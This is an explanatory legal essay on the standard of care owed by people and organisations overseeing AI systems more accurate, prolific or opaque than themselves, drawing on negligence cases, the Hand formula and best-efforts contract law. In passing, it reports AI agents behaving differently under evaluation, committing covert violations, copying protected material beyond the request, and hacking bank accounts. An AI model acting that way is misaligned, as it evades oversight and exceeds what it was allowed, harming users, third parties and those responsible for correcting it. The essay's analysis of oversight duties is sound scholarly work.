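# Reasonable diligence in overseeing AI systems more capable than their overseers

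## What it means for a system to outstrip its overseers

Reasonable diligence in overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) is the care that the law requires of an AI system's overseers, the people and organisations who must check its work and correct or stop it when it goes wrong. The law has long required care of other supervisors, such as senior surgeons overseeing trainees and boards of directors overseeing company accounts. These duties usually rest on the assumption that the supervisor could notice a mistake, but that assumption is much weaker when an AI system does the task better than the people checking it.

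Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to read scans for cancer and requires a doctor to approve every result. According to the hospital's records, the system is right more often than the doctor. On one scan the system reports no cancer, and the doctor finds nothing unusual and approves the result. Eight months later the patient learns that there was a tumour all along, and asks whether the doctor was careless. It is hard to say what the doctor should have done differently. There are only two possible answers, so when the doctor and the system disagree, one of them must be right, and it is more often the system. Overruling it on a hunch will usually make things worse, but a doctor who always approves adds nothing. What does reasonable care require of someone checking work that they could not have done as well themselves?

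### Accuracy, volume and opacity

A system can outstrip its overseer in accuracy, in volume or in opacity, and the remedies differ.

A system most plainly outstrips its overseers when it gives the right answer more often than they do. Microsoft's diagnostic system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, according to *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026). An overseer may be able to read every output of such a system and follow all of its reasoning, and still be less reliable than the system.

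A system can outstrip its overseers by volume, producing more than they have time to review even if they could judge any single output well. Software is a current example. By the start of 2026, the creator of Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, was reporting that the tool had written all of his own contributions to it over the previous month. More staff, slower output or checks on a sample can help with volume, but they help less when the reviewer would not recognise an error on reading it.

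A system is opaque when it relies on patterns or reasoning that people cannot follow. REDMOD, an experimental system from a research team led by the Mayo Clinic, searches routine abdominal CT scans for early signs of pancreatic cancer by analysing the texture and structure of tissue on scans that look normal to a doctor (Ya Libnan, *AI is helping scientists see Pancreatic cancer before it becomes visible*, 2026). In results published in the medical journal *Gut* in April 2026, REDMOD identified 73 per cent of the cancers before doctors had diagnosed them, nearly double the rate of specialists reading the same scans (Chen, *Pancreatic Cancer Detection 3 Years Early With Mayo AI*, 2026). The warning came 475 days before diagnosis on average, though the system still needs further testing (International Business Times, *AI Spots Hidden Signs of Pancreatic Cancer Years Before Diagnosis*, 2026).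 The 73 per cent figure does not measure how many healthy patients the system would wrongly flag, which a doctor would want to know when a flagged scan looks normal.

REDMOD outstrips radiologists in both accuracy and opacity, but a system may outstrip people in only one of accuracy, opacity and volume. A pocket calculator is far more accurate than its owner, and this causes no concern. A junk-mail filter outstrips people only in volume, and any recipient would spot its mistakes.

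The legal scholar Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, uses a similar grouping, "speed, scale, and smarts", for the ways AI agents may come to exceed people. The article covers how the legal system as a whole would be affected by superintelligence, meaning AI that generally outperforms humans at intellectual and economically valuable work. Much of it concerns AI agents that write and enforce law. Kolt observes that existing law was made for humans and human organisations. Negligence, for example, measures conduct against a "reasonable person", and it is unclear how that standard applies to systems that think faster than any person and operate in large numbers. Kolt also expects very capable agents to be able to avoid open violations of the law while committing covert ones that people cannot readily detect. Testing the agents beforehand may not solve this, because current agents often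 behave differently under evaluation. Kolt adds that if AI systems come to write legal rules, the rules might require standards of care that no human could meet, such as precautions against more risks than a person could comprehend.

Kolt takes seriously the counterargument that corporations and governments have exceeded the powers of any individual for centuries, and that courts have had to consider what a "reasonable corporation" would do. Kolt considers their record on such questions mixed. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a corporation's work passes through people whom a court can question, and much of an AI system's work does not. In any case, the hospital's problem does not depend on superintelligence, since a tool that can only read one kind of scan is enough to cause it.

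### Doing a task and checking it

People can sometimes check a system's work on a task even when the system is better at the task than they are. In the usual example, Sudoku, a partly filled grid can be hard to solve, but anyone can check a completed one by confirming that each digit appears exactly once in every row, column and box (Bonato 2018). Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, calls this gap between solving and checking "asymmetry of verification" and considers it one of the most important ideas in AI at present.

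A long-term forecast has no such gap. Predicting the state of a country's economy twenty years from now is hard, and so is checking the prediction, because no evidence available today can show whether it is right. A reviewer can still look for arithmetic errors or see how earlier forecasts by the same method turned out.

Between these extremes, how hard an answer is to check depends a lot on what comes with it. Deciding whether a very large number is the product of two primes can be extremely hard, but if someone supplies the two primes, a computer can confirm it in moments. A mathematical proof in a form that a computer can check line by line has the same advantage. The difficulty also depends on what the reviewer has to confirm. Once somebody points to a security hole in a program, another programmer can usually confirm that it is there. Confirming that a program has no holes is much harder,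 since it means ruling out every route an attacker might take. Approving a system's work tends to be this harder kind of task, because the overseer is vouching that nothing is wrong.

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about how often checking work is easier than doing it. The forum post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* traces its author's differences with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to this one point. The author's best guess is that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify.

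In medical diagnosis, doctors can check some of a system's findings directly but not others. A doctor who would have missed a hairline fracture may see it at once when software circles it. When REDMOD flags a pancreas that looks normal, the doctor has nothing comparable to look at and can check the warning only indirectly, through another test, a later scan, or the system's record on earlier patients.

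The doctor can improve the system's results despite being a much worse diagnostician. In an invented example, the system misreads 100 of 1,000 scans, and the doctor working alone would misread 250. If the doctor overrules the system on just 50 scans, correcting 30 of its errors and spoiling 20 of its right answers, 90 errors remain instead of 100. The catch rate, which is the share of the system's errors that a check finds, is 30 per cent here. That figure alone doesn't show whether the check helps, because with 40 spoiled answers the catch rate would be the same but 110 errors would remain. The doctor therefore needs some ability to tell which disagreements are worth acting on, and may lack it when the system is opaque.

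### Who the overseers are

So far the overseer has been a single doctor, but the hospital and the company that built the system are overseers too. The company is the developer, which builds and trains the AI system. The hospital is the deployer, which puts the system to use. The doctor is an individual reviewer. The three have different information and powers.

The reviewing doctor sees one output at a time, together with the patient and the patient's history. The doctor can reject a result, correct a report, order another test or pass the case to someone senior, but cannot tell from a single scan whether the system has begun to fail on a certain type of patient. The hospital can detect such a failure if it keeps records and compares the system's results with what later happened to patients. It can also decide who gets the tool, how many minutes a doctor has for each scan, and whether to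 keep using the system. The developer has the training data and test results and can retrain or redesign the system, but it may learn little about how patients fare unless hospitals report back.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, makes a similar division. It separates three kinds of oversight: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of the system's performance over many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts. One example is a tool that searches head scans for bleeding. A radiologist who spots a false result overrides it and changes the report. A clinical safety officer watches for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. A governance committee can limit the tool to certain groups of patients, and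 the clinical lead can suspend it for some conditions and report the fault to the vendor. Most of these powers belong to the hospital, and a radiologist working alone can only override results and change reports.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight (2024)* lists four conditions that overseers must meet to be effective. They need causal power, meaning that some action open to them would avert the risk. They need epistemic access, meaning that they know the risk is imminent and which action would reduce it. They also need enough self-control to carry out the action, and they must want to reduce the risk. The doctor in the hospital case is conscientious and attentive, and has causal power, since refusing approval would have stopped the result. But the doctor lacks epistemic access, and studying the screen more carefully may not provide it.

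The European Union's AI Act also divides the work of oversight. According to Bauer's summary in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee and override them, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, adds that people's ability to oversee a system decays precisely when the system is good, and that nobody can detect the decay from the output.

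### The four elements of negligence

When harm follows, the usual legal route to compensation is negligence, the civil wrong of causing harm by failing to take reasonable care where care was owed. A claimant has to establish four elements:

- **Duty:** the defendant owed the claimant a duty to take care.
- **Breach:** the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care, the level of care against which a court measures it.
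- **Causation:** the breach brought about the harm.
- **Damage:** the claimant suffered a loss that the law recognises.

The main difficulty in the hospital case is breach. Doctors and hospitals owe their patients care, and a cancer that goes untreated for eight months can do obvious damage. The developer's duty is a little less certain. *The AI Criminal Mastermind (2026)* assumes that professional developers owe a duty to their customers, but says only that they may owe one to third parties. Causation can also be an obstacle, because a careless glance at the scan did not cause the harm if a careful look would have missed the tumour too. But nobody can say what a careful look would have found without first defining a careful look, which is a question of breach.

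Breach depends partly on what the defendant should have foreseen. *Law at the Speed of AI (2026)* explains that courts assess this objectively, by asking what a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen. It also describes how individual reviewers can be put in an uncomfortable position, because in some fields the law in effect requires people to use automated systems, as financial regulation does for monitoring transactions, and then holds them responsible for the outcome. A reviewer may be in breach either for declining to use the better system or for trusting it.

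### Two simple answers

One answer is that an overseer who could not have noticed the error is not at fault. Moral responsibility typically requires both a causal link to the outcome and sufficient understanding of the situation, according to *Don't blame me (2026)*, an experimental study of people overseeing a drone. When the drone crashed, participants who had been given no real choice felt that they had known less and had done less to cause the crash than those who had a choice. The law need not follow these findings about moral responsibility, but lawyers have a similar argument. Courts often weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin considers a hospital tool that detects tumours through patterns no clinician can perceive. Clinicians cannot check such a tool by eye, so the burden "effectively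 approaches infinity", and some would conclude that failing to do so is not negligent.

Htin also proposes separate duties for deployers and developers, because if inability to notice errors excused everyone, an organisation would be safer from being sued the less its reviewers understood. The excuse is much more persuasive for the doctor at the screen than for the hospital that chose both the system and the doctor and knew how they compared.

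The opposite answer is that an overseer who cannot notice errors should not be overseeing. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) comes close to this view. It treats the ability to detect failures as the one requirement common to all oversight, and notes that some systems are too fast or too poorly understood for anyone to supervise in real time. Having a human in the loop therefore does not by itself show that oversight is adequate, and the developer or deployer has to make the case that its supervision is sufficient for the risk. On this view, the fault in the hospital was the decision to present the doctor's signature as a safeguard, made well before the tumour was missed.

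This answer also has drawbacks. Htin warns that a regulator who demands a check no human can reliably perform in effect requires a breach of duty. Taking the doctor out of the process does not make the system safer, and doctors working without the system have a higher error rate. Strictly applied, the rule would keep a tool like REDMOD out of hospitals until radiologists could see what it detects, which would harm patients whose cancers only the software could have found.

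## Reasonable care and the overseer's own limits

Courts decided long before AI that a defendant's honest best effort was not enough. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a landowner named Menlove built a stack of damp hay near his neighbour's two cottages. People warned him repeatedly that it might catch fire. According to Petersen's *Vaughan v. Menlove*, a summary of the case, he put a chimney through the stack as a precaution and left it where it was. The hay caught fire, and the cottages burned down. Menlove's lawyers argued that he had used his best judgment in good faith and should not have to pay for lacking better judgment. The judges held him to the caution of a person of ordinary prudence, reasoning that if each defendant's own judgment set the standard, there would be as many standards as defendants.

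This rule is the objective standard of care. Menlove knew of the danger and could easily have moved the hay. A judge in a later case recalled that Menlove "said he would chance it", in an exchange that the legal research company Alexi reproduces. He is therefore less like the doctor who approved the missed tumour than like a hospital whose records show that its system keeps failing on one group of patients, and which responds by having doctors sign each report. The hospital may sincerely believe that the signatures protect patients, as Menlove may have believed that his chimney would prevent a fire, but that belief does not make either precaution adequate.

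*Nettleship v Weston* (1971) is a harder case, because the defendant could not have done better. Mrs Weston was learning to drive, with her friend Mr Nettleship teaching her, when she mounted the kerb and hit a lamp-post, breaking his kneecap. He sued her, and the English Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a skilled and experienced driver. Lord Denning wanted a rule that "eliminates the personal equation", and said of the learner that "his incompetent best is not good enough". Lord Justice Megaw wanted to avoid "the vagaries of a fluctuating standard", under which courts would have to decide how much care to expect from each beginner.

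The court in *Nettleship v Weston* also found Mr Nettleship, the overseer in the car, partly at fault for the crash and halved his damages. He knew Mrs Weston was a beginner, but Lord Denning held that only an agreement to waive any claim would have defeated his case. Australian courts for a time made an exception for passengers who knew that a driver was unskilled and had volunteered to supervise, but the High Court of Australia abandoned it in 2008. So a hospital would probably gain little by warning patients that its doctors cannot fully check the system.

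Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, follows earlier tort scholars in describing such rules as "pockets" of strict liability, meaning liability that does not depend on a lack of care. A learner who cannot drive well is still liable for the harm they cause. This rule is tolerable because most adults can learn to drive safely, and the learner is an exception. By contrast, no radiologist can see the tissue patterns that REDMOD, the pancreatic cancer system, detects, so a reasonable doctor would miss them too. Under the objective standard, overseers cannot excuse a failure by showing that they are less able than others, but they can still argue that every human overseer would have failed.

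### Asking someone senior

Junior doctors often have to do work they have not yet mastered. In *Wilsher v Essex AHA*, the leading English case on them, the outcome depended on a check that failed. A junior doctor in a special care unit was monitoring the oxygen in a premature baby's blood and put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery. He asked a senior registrar to check his work, but the registrar missed the mistake and repeated it when he replaced the catheter some hours later. The monitor gave misleading readings, and the baby received too much oxygen.

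The Court of Appeal ruled in 1986 that a hospital doctor must show the skill appropriate to the post, however inexperienced the doctor is, as UK Human Rights Blog's *What can reasonably be expected of junior doctors* (2017) explains. The junior doctor in that case had met the standard because he had asked someone senior to check, but the registrar was negligent. The House of Lords later overturned the result on causation but left the rule about the post in place, as Levy notes in *Wilsher revisited*.

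Under this rule, a hospital that creates a post for catching the system's mistakes cannot lower the standard of care by filling it with someone who is unable to catch them. Sir Nicolas Browne-Wilkinson, one of the Wilsher judges, would have judged the junior doctor more leniently. He thought the hospital could instead be directly liable for failing to provide doctors with enough skill.

A more recent case, *FB v Princess Alexandra Hospital NHS Trust* (2017), shows the difference between what an overseer cannot do and what anyone in the job should do. An ambulance brought a 13-month-old girl to hospital before five in the morning. A junior doctor examined her, diagnosed a respiratory infection and sent her home. The girl had a serious bacterial infection, which left her with brain damage and profound deafness. The trial judge found that the signs were subtle and needed what one expert called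 "a senior pair of eyeballs", so the doctor was not negligent for missing them. But the doctor had also failed to find out why the parents had come at that hour. They had seen their daughter's eyes rolling and would have said so if asked. The judge excused this too, because he thought a consultant would have asked a better question. The Court of Appeal overruled him on this point, because taking a history is a basic task that medical students learn early.

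A doctor reviewing an AI system's report on a scan can likewise make some checks without being able to detect what the system detects. The doctor can confirm that the scan belongs to the right patient, that the system has been tested on similar patients, and that the result fits the symptoms. Omitting these checks would be careless however good the system is. They would not have revealed the hidden tumour, though. The junior in Wilsher could ask a senior about problems that such checks miss, but a doctor supervising a system that outperforms every colleague has no one more capable to ask. Running the same system again is a poor substitute. The Wilsher registrar knew more than the junior and still made the same mistake, and a system is even more likely to repeat its own.

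The junior passed the question to someone with a better chance of answering it. A doctor with no senior to ask may still be able to order a different test, arrange a later scan or send the case to an independently built system. If none of these is available, a careful doctor tells the hospital that the check cannot be done, rather than signing as if it had been. The doctor has then done what the job allows. Whether the hospital has done enough is a separate question that depends on which precautions were worth their cost.

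### The Hand formula

The best-known way of weighing precautions comes from an American case about an absent overseer. In January 1944, the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor after a tug's crew adjusted the barge's mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker and sank after the tanker's propeller tore a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking, because the attendant its owner employed to live aboard had gone ashore the evening before.

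In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept the attendant on board. He said that it depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the seriousness of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

Hand gave no figures. He concluded that in a crowded wartime harbour, with short winter days, the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. Juries, too, usually weigh the likelihood of harm, its severity and the available precautions without arithmetic.

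Written this way, the formula suits a precaution that removes the whole risk. Most checks on an AI system remove only part of it. If a precaution lowers the probability of harm from P₀ to P₁, the right comparison is

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L.

The cost of human review should be compared with the harm it prevents, which may be much less than the total harm the system causes. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs a year, of which 100 are seriously wrong, and each serious error causes $50,000 of harm. The total harm is $5 million a year, or $500 per output. Having people read every output costs $400,000 a year, or $40 per output. If the readers find only five of the 100 errors, they prevent $250,000 of harm, or $25 per output, which is less than the review costs.

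The table compares three precautions for this imaginary system. The third limits the system to cases where another test can confirm or refute its answer. The deployer and its customers give up the benefit of using it in the remaining cases.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Serious errors avoided | Harm avoided | Does reasonable care require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People read every output | $400,000 | 5 | $250,000 | No |
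| An independent second system, with experts following up disagreements | $300,000 | 40 | $2 million | Yes |
| Confining use to testable cases, in addition to the second system | $1 million | 30 more | $1.5 million | Yes |

Whether reasonable care requires human reading depends on how much each error costs as well as how many the readers catch. If each error cost more than $80,000, catching five would justify spending $400,000 on the reading, and reasonable care would require it even though the readers missed 95 per cent of the errors. But if the readers also made two right answers wrong each year, and each of these did as much harm as a system error, the saving in the first row would fall to $150,000.

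The two worthwhile precautions still leave thirty serious errors a year, which cause $1.5 million of harm. If no further precaution is worth its cost, nobody has been negligent and the people harmed recover nothing. Selbst expects this to become common as AI spreads, with fewer accidents overall and fewer victims who can blame anyone. Refusing to use the system at all is also a precaution, but the lost benefits count against it.

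Victims can lose even when the deployer was careless. A claimant normally has to prove a case on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. Suppose the deployer never bought the second system, which would have found only 40 per cent of the errors. On that figure alone, the system probably would not have helped any given claimant. But if the hospital has kept the scan, somebody can run it through the second system to see whether it finds the error, an option that does not exist for human reviewers.

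Some legal scholars object to this way of reasoning when the harm is bodily injury. Keating, for example, argues that people should avert physical harm as far as they reasonably can, instead of trading it against other costs. On that view, the third precaution would be easier to justify because the forgone benefit would count for less. Human reading at a moderate loss would also be easier to justify. The example would still show which checks avert harm and how much they avert.

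### When one check is impossible

The example also answers Htin's argument that the Hand formula breaks down when a clinician's burden of checking a system by eye is infinite. The formula correctly does not require a precaution whose burden is infinite, but that alone does not excuse the hospital from taking others. Entering infinity in the table's first row leaves the other two rows unchanged, because a second system and a limit on use do not depend on what the clinician can see.

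To make the burden definite, Htin would replace an open-ended demand for vigilance with three sets of duties.

The deployer would have to design the reviewer's job around what people can do. A court might require judges to write down their own reasoning before seeing a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk, so that the estimate does not anchor them. A lender's system might flag applications that are unlike its training data. The deployer would also have to train staff on both the system's normal use and its failures, as American rail regulators already require for automatic train control.

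The developer would have to show that the system is technically robust, mainly by following a recognised standard such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Without that evidence, a court would presume the developer negligent after an unexplained harm. Htin argues that it is usually cheaper for one developer to build in ways to understand a system than for thousands of users to work around the lack of them.

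Deployers and developers would share a duty to monitor the system after release. Developers would fix known faults, and deployers would report serious failures and near misses to a central database. The reports would warn others and supply figures for P, the probability of harm used in the Hand formula.

The monitoring duty is the most useful part for a system that people cannot check by eye, since it draws on many cases instead of one. The other two parts are weaker than they look. Htin would treat using an opaque system in a high-stakes setting as a breach if the system lacks aids such as maps of the features it relied on. But a map pointing to a normal-looking patch of pancreas may not help a radiologist decide whether the warning is right. Htin also equates developers' burden with the cost of complying with a standard, and compliance may not reduce errors by much. Choi (2024), in *Negligence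 Liability for AI Developers*, points out that the NIST framework leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to "human judgment" and acknowledges that experts do not yet agree on reliable ways to measure the qualities it lists. A developer could document every step and still not know how many errors its customers' checks will find.

### Custom and The T.J. Hooper

Following common practice in a business does not prove reasonable care, though defendants often argue that it does. Judge Hand rejected that argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*. In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges up the American coast when a gale sank the barges. Other vessels had heard a radio forecast and taken shelter. The two tugs had no working radio sets, and their owners argued that tug companies did not usually supply them. Hand held that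 the tugs should have had them. He wrote that common practice is often reasonable practice, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up a new device, and that courts must decide in the end what care requires.

Custom still matters under this rule. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that courts treat a departure from an industry's safety customs as strong evidence of negligence. A company that skips a test its competitors all run will find it hard to justify the omission. Running the test gives the company some protection, but the claimant can still argue that the whole industry should be doing more.

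Choi applies the objective standard to developers in a similar way. Everyone who builds AI models, from unpaid hobbyists to highly paid experts, should know the techniques that a reasonably prudent model builder would know, and ignorance of a common technique is no excuse. The law would not expect them to use new research until it is well established. It can also account for a person's role, so a worker who cleans training data need not know as much as someone with a doctorate in machine learning.

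Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI systems, so a practice they share is weaker evidence of reasonable care than a custom in a larger field. If hundreds of hospitals separately adopt a checking procedure, they have probably learned something from their own patients, and a hospital that departs from it needs a reason. But if four AI developers use the same procedure, three may have copied the fourth. Each developer also has a large influence on the custom against which a court would measure it. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that competition could spread bad practices too, since a company that takes fewer precautions puts pressure on its rivals to do the same.

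Choi is more hopeful about small numbers. Commercial developers use similar methods and belong to a fairly small community, which could help them agree on common standards. Choi even suggests judging them by custom, as courts traditionally judge doctors, because practices are changing quickly and a single standard would be hard to settle. Experts would have to describe the industry's practices in open court, which would bring useful facts to light, and developers would still be liable for plainly unacceptable practices. But relying on custom would also give up the rule in *The T.J. Hooper* where courts are likely to need it most, because the members of such a small industry could all fall behind together.

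One company's practice can show that a precaution is practical, even if it doesn't establish a custom. In 1928 only one tug line regularly supplied radios, but that was enough to show that a tug could carry one at an acceptable price. Similarly, if one AI developer regularly uses an independent second system to check its outputs, its competitors will find it hard to argue that the precaution is impossible or ruinously expensive. A technique that exists only in a research paper proves much less, because nobody yet knows what it costs or how well it works in daily use.

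### Foreseeing the error

Negligence requires people to guard only against harm that they could reasonably have foreseen. Opaque systems fail in ways that surprise even the people who built them, and several scholars conclude that many of the resulting injuries will fall outside the law of negligence. Selbst's version concerns the people who use AI tools, and runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is negligent only if greater care would have avoided the harm.
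2. Many AI tools are valuable because they find patterns that people cannot, so a user often cannot tell a wrong output from a right one at the time.
3. No amount of care over that output would then reveal the error.
4. If it was reasonable to use the tool in the first place, it cannot be unreasonable to miss an error that nobody could detect.

The injured person therefore has no claim against the user, unless the court in effect imposes strict liability. Selbst observes that in medicine, people tend to learn that a diagnosis was wrong from the injury itself, which is too late to decide whether to trust the tool.

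The usual reply is that a defendant need only foresee the general kind of harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) uses an example from the legal scholar W. Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home, and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same foreseeable dangers. Likewise, a developer or hospital cannot know which patient a system will misdiagnose, but it can foresee that the system will misdiagnose some.

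Selbst largely accepts this. In 2016, AlphaGo astonished experts with a move they thought no human would make, but it was still a move in Go. Similarly, a diagnostic tool that fails in a surprising way still causes the injuries one would expect from a wrong diagnosis. Selbst's main concern is that the user could not have avoided the error, even if the kind of harm was foreseeable. For the doctor using the tool, this objection seems right to me when it concerns errors that no check available to the doctor would reveal.

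That argument is much less persuasive for the hospital. The owner of the *Anna C* did not have to know on which night she would break loose, because it was enough that barges in a crowded harbour sometimes did and that an attendant would help. Similarly, a hospital that expects about 100 serious errors a year can choose precautions that reduce the number without knowing where the errors will occur. It also decides which patients to use the tool for and what other checks to use with it, and it can revise those decisions as results come in.

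Some errors also become easier to detect with experience or better design. Selbst describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, probably because these patients sought help early and hospitals treated them urgently, but a doctor who relied on it might have sent vulnerable people home. The researchers noticed the problem because they had built a model people could inspect, and because the link between asthma and lower risk made no medical sense to them. If the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer instead, Selbst adds, doctors would not have known what to make of it.

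Developers can also argue that nobody could have predicted the chain of events inside the system that led to the injury. Abungu replies that developers chose to build such systems when they could have used simpler models that people can follow, such as short decision trees, and that they usually preferred opaque models because they perform better. Abungu also rejects the defence that the whole industry made the same choice, on the principle of *The T.J. Hooper*. Abungu's argument does not show that the choice was careless, since for some tasks a simpler model would make more errors and hurt more people. But a developer who knowingly accepts unpredictability in return for performance can foresee that the system may fail in ways nobody predicted, and should plan for such failures.

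Abungu thinks American law on breach already handles this well enough, because juries consider the general risk and what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. The obstacle comes earlier, when a judge decides whether the developer owed the claimant a duty. In some states the claimant must show at that stage that the particular injury was foreseeable, and may lose before a jury hears the evidence. Abungu proposes that in cases involving autonomous agents, courts deciding on duty treat personal injury as foreseeable whenever it results from misuse, malfunction or misalignment (a system's pursuit of aims that conflict with what people intended). Developers could still contest breach and causation.

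Agents also weaken Selbst's assurance that the kind of harm will be familiar, which he based on single-purpose tools. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material that the user never asked for. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a model that is told to make money and hacks into bank accounts. They think this was at least arguably foreseeable to the developer, even if nobody predicted it. They also note that many leading developers publicly acknowledge the risk of serious misuse, which makes it harder for those developers to argue in court that such misuse was unforeseeable. Court outcomes remain uncertain because judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable when their real reason is that making the defendant pay seems unfair.

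## Best efforts, due diligence and promises of a result

Negligence law protects people who have no agreement with the defendant. Much AI oversight also rests on contracts, in which the parties can choose how much the overseer has to achieve. For example, a hospital might hire an outside firm to check its scan-reading system. The firm could promise to look carefully for errors or to find them. If it promises to find them and misses one, it has broken the contract, however carefully it looked.

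French lawyers call the duty to try an obligation of means and the duty to succeed an obligation of result. A doctor ordinarily promises careful treatment, not a cure, whereas a courier promises that the parcel will arrive. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that works to harmonise private law, draws the same distinction in its model rules, the Principles of International Commercial Contracts (2016). Under Article 5.1.4, a party that owes a specific result must achieve it, while a party that owes best efforts must try as hard as "a reasonable person of the same kind" would in the same circumstances.

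The official comments, which appear in UNILEX's *Preamble (Purpose of the Principles)*, compare two distributors. One promises 15,000 sales in a year, sells 13,000 and is in breach. The other promises its best efforts to expand sales. It has to advertise, visit customers and provide proper service, as a reasonable distributor would, but poor sales alone do not put it in breach. The standard is what a reasonable party "of the same kind" would do, so a specialist firm chosen for its expertise has to do more than a less sophisticated one.

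### Which duty an oversight contract creates

Contracts are often unclear about which duty they impose. Article 5.1.5 lists four factors for deciding, and all of them are relevant to the hospital's contract with the checking firm.

The first is the wording. A builder who undertakes that work "will be completed before 31 December" guarantees the date, while one who undertakes "to try" to finish by then does not. A firm that agrees to "identify all missed cancers" has promised a result that it probably cannot deliver. Under another of the Principles, courts should prefer to read an unclear term against the party that supplied it, so a firm that advertises "full human oversight" in its standard terms risks having that phrase read against it.

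An unusually high fee also suggests a guarantee, as does a clause that makes payment depend on success or imposes a penalty for failure. If the firm charges a few dollars a scan, it probably did not mean to insure the hospital against every missed tumour.

The third factor is how much risk of failure the task normally carries. In the official comments, a space agency agrees to put a satellite into orbit when 22 per cent of past launches have failed. It owes only the diligence that such launches require given the present state of technology. A seller who agrees to deliver 20 tons of steel, however, must deliver it. A firm that catches 30 per cent of errors fails far more often than the launches did, so a court should hesitate to find that it guaranteed a result. Keeping a copy of every scan, or switching the system off within an hour of a request, normally carries much less risk, so a promise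 to do either is more like the promise to deliver steel.

Finally, it matters how far the other party can influence the outcome. A company that teaches a new chemical process cannot guarantee that the customer's engineers will master it, because they may not attend or pay attention. The hospital controls the quality of the scans, the time allowed for each one and access to patients' histories. The more the firm's success depends on these things, the less its promise looks like a guarantee. UNILEX also reproduces a duty to co-operate, under which the hospital would have to give the firm the help it could reasonably expect.

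When an AI system is more capable than its overseers, the risk of failure will usually point towards a duty of effort. But one contract can contain both a duty of effort and a duty to achieve a result. A repair firm may owe best efforts on the quality of its repair but guarantee that it will replace certain parts. The checking firm could owe best efforts on finding real errors but guarantee that it will read every scan within a day and find at least 60 of every 100 errors that the hospital secretly plants. The hospital could then measure part of the firm's performance, though planted errors may be easier to find than real ones.

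If the contract does not specify quality, Article 5.1.6 requires work that is reasonable and at least average. The reasonableness requirement lets a court demand better than average work when the whole market's standard is poor, much as *The T.J. Hooper* does in negligence. That could matter in a young industry whose AI checkers have low catch rates.

Legislators also use the language of effort. Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce the risks they identify "in as far as technically feasible", which refers to what technology allows. Article 10 requires training data for those systems to be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete", but does not specify whose abilities set the standard. Courts interpreting contracts have also struggled with that question.

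### How much the promisor has to spend

In the leading American case on best efforts, Falstaff Brewing bought the Ballantine beer brands in 1972 for $4 million plus a royalty of 50 cents a barrel for six years, and promised to use its "best efforts to promote and maintain a high volume of sales". Falstaff claimed to have lost $22 million on Ballantine by June 1975. Paul Kalmanovitz, who had taken control of Falstaff that spring, cut Ballantine's yearly advertising from $1 million to $115,000 and closed four of Falstaff's six retail distribution centres. Falstaff returned to profit, but by 1977 Ballantine's sales were 63 per cent below their 1974 level. The seller's trustee sued for the lost royalties.

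The trustee won in *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing Corporation* (1979). Judge Friendly explained that the promise did not require Falstaff to bankrupt itself, but once the danger of insolvency had passed, Falstaff had to explore whether it could slow the decline in Ballantine's sales without substantial losses. Treating Ballantine as well as its own beers was not enough, because Falstaff was free to let its own brands shrink to increase its profits but had promised not to do that with Ballantine.

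The trustee only had to show that Falstaff did not care about Ballantine's volume, not identify the steps Falstaff should have taken. Falstaff then had to prove that it could have done nothing significant without financial disaster. This approach would help a hospital suing its checking firm, since the hospital may not know which checks would have worked. If the hospital can show that the firm dismissed half its reviewers to save money and never looked at the effect on errors, the firm would have to show that nothing affordable would have helped.

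Friendly did not settle whether the effort required depends on the promisor's own ability. In a footnote, he called New York law "far from clear", observing that some cases require good faith in light of one's "own capabilities", while another required performance as good as that of "the average prudent comparable" company. New York courts also disagree about whether to enforce a best-efforts clause that contains no objective criteria, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Commercial Division update enforcement of best efforts clauses*. A hospital would therefore do well to state in the contract how it will judge the firm's efforts.

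English contracts usually use the term "endeavours". In *Rhodia v Huntsman* (2007), the High Court suggested that reasonable endeavours probably require a party to take only one reasonable course, while best endeavours require all the reasonable courses available. Many contracts use an intermediate phrase, "all reasonable endeavours". The trial judge in a dispute between the airline Jet2 and Blackpool Airport saw no difference between this phrase and "best endeavours", as XXIV's *Jet2.com Ltd v Blackpool Airport Ltd [2011] EWHC 1529 (Comm)* records.

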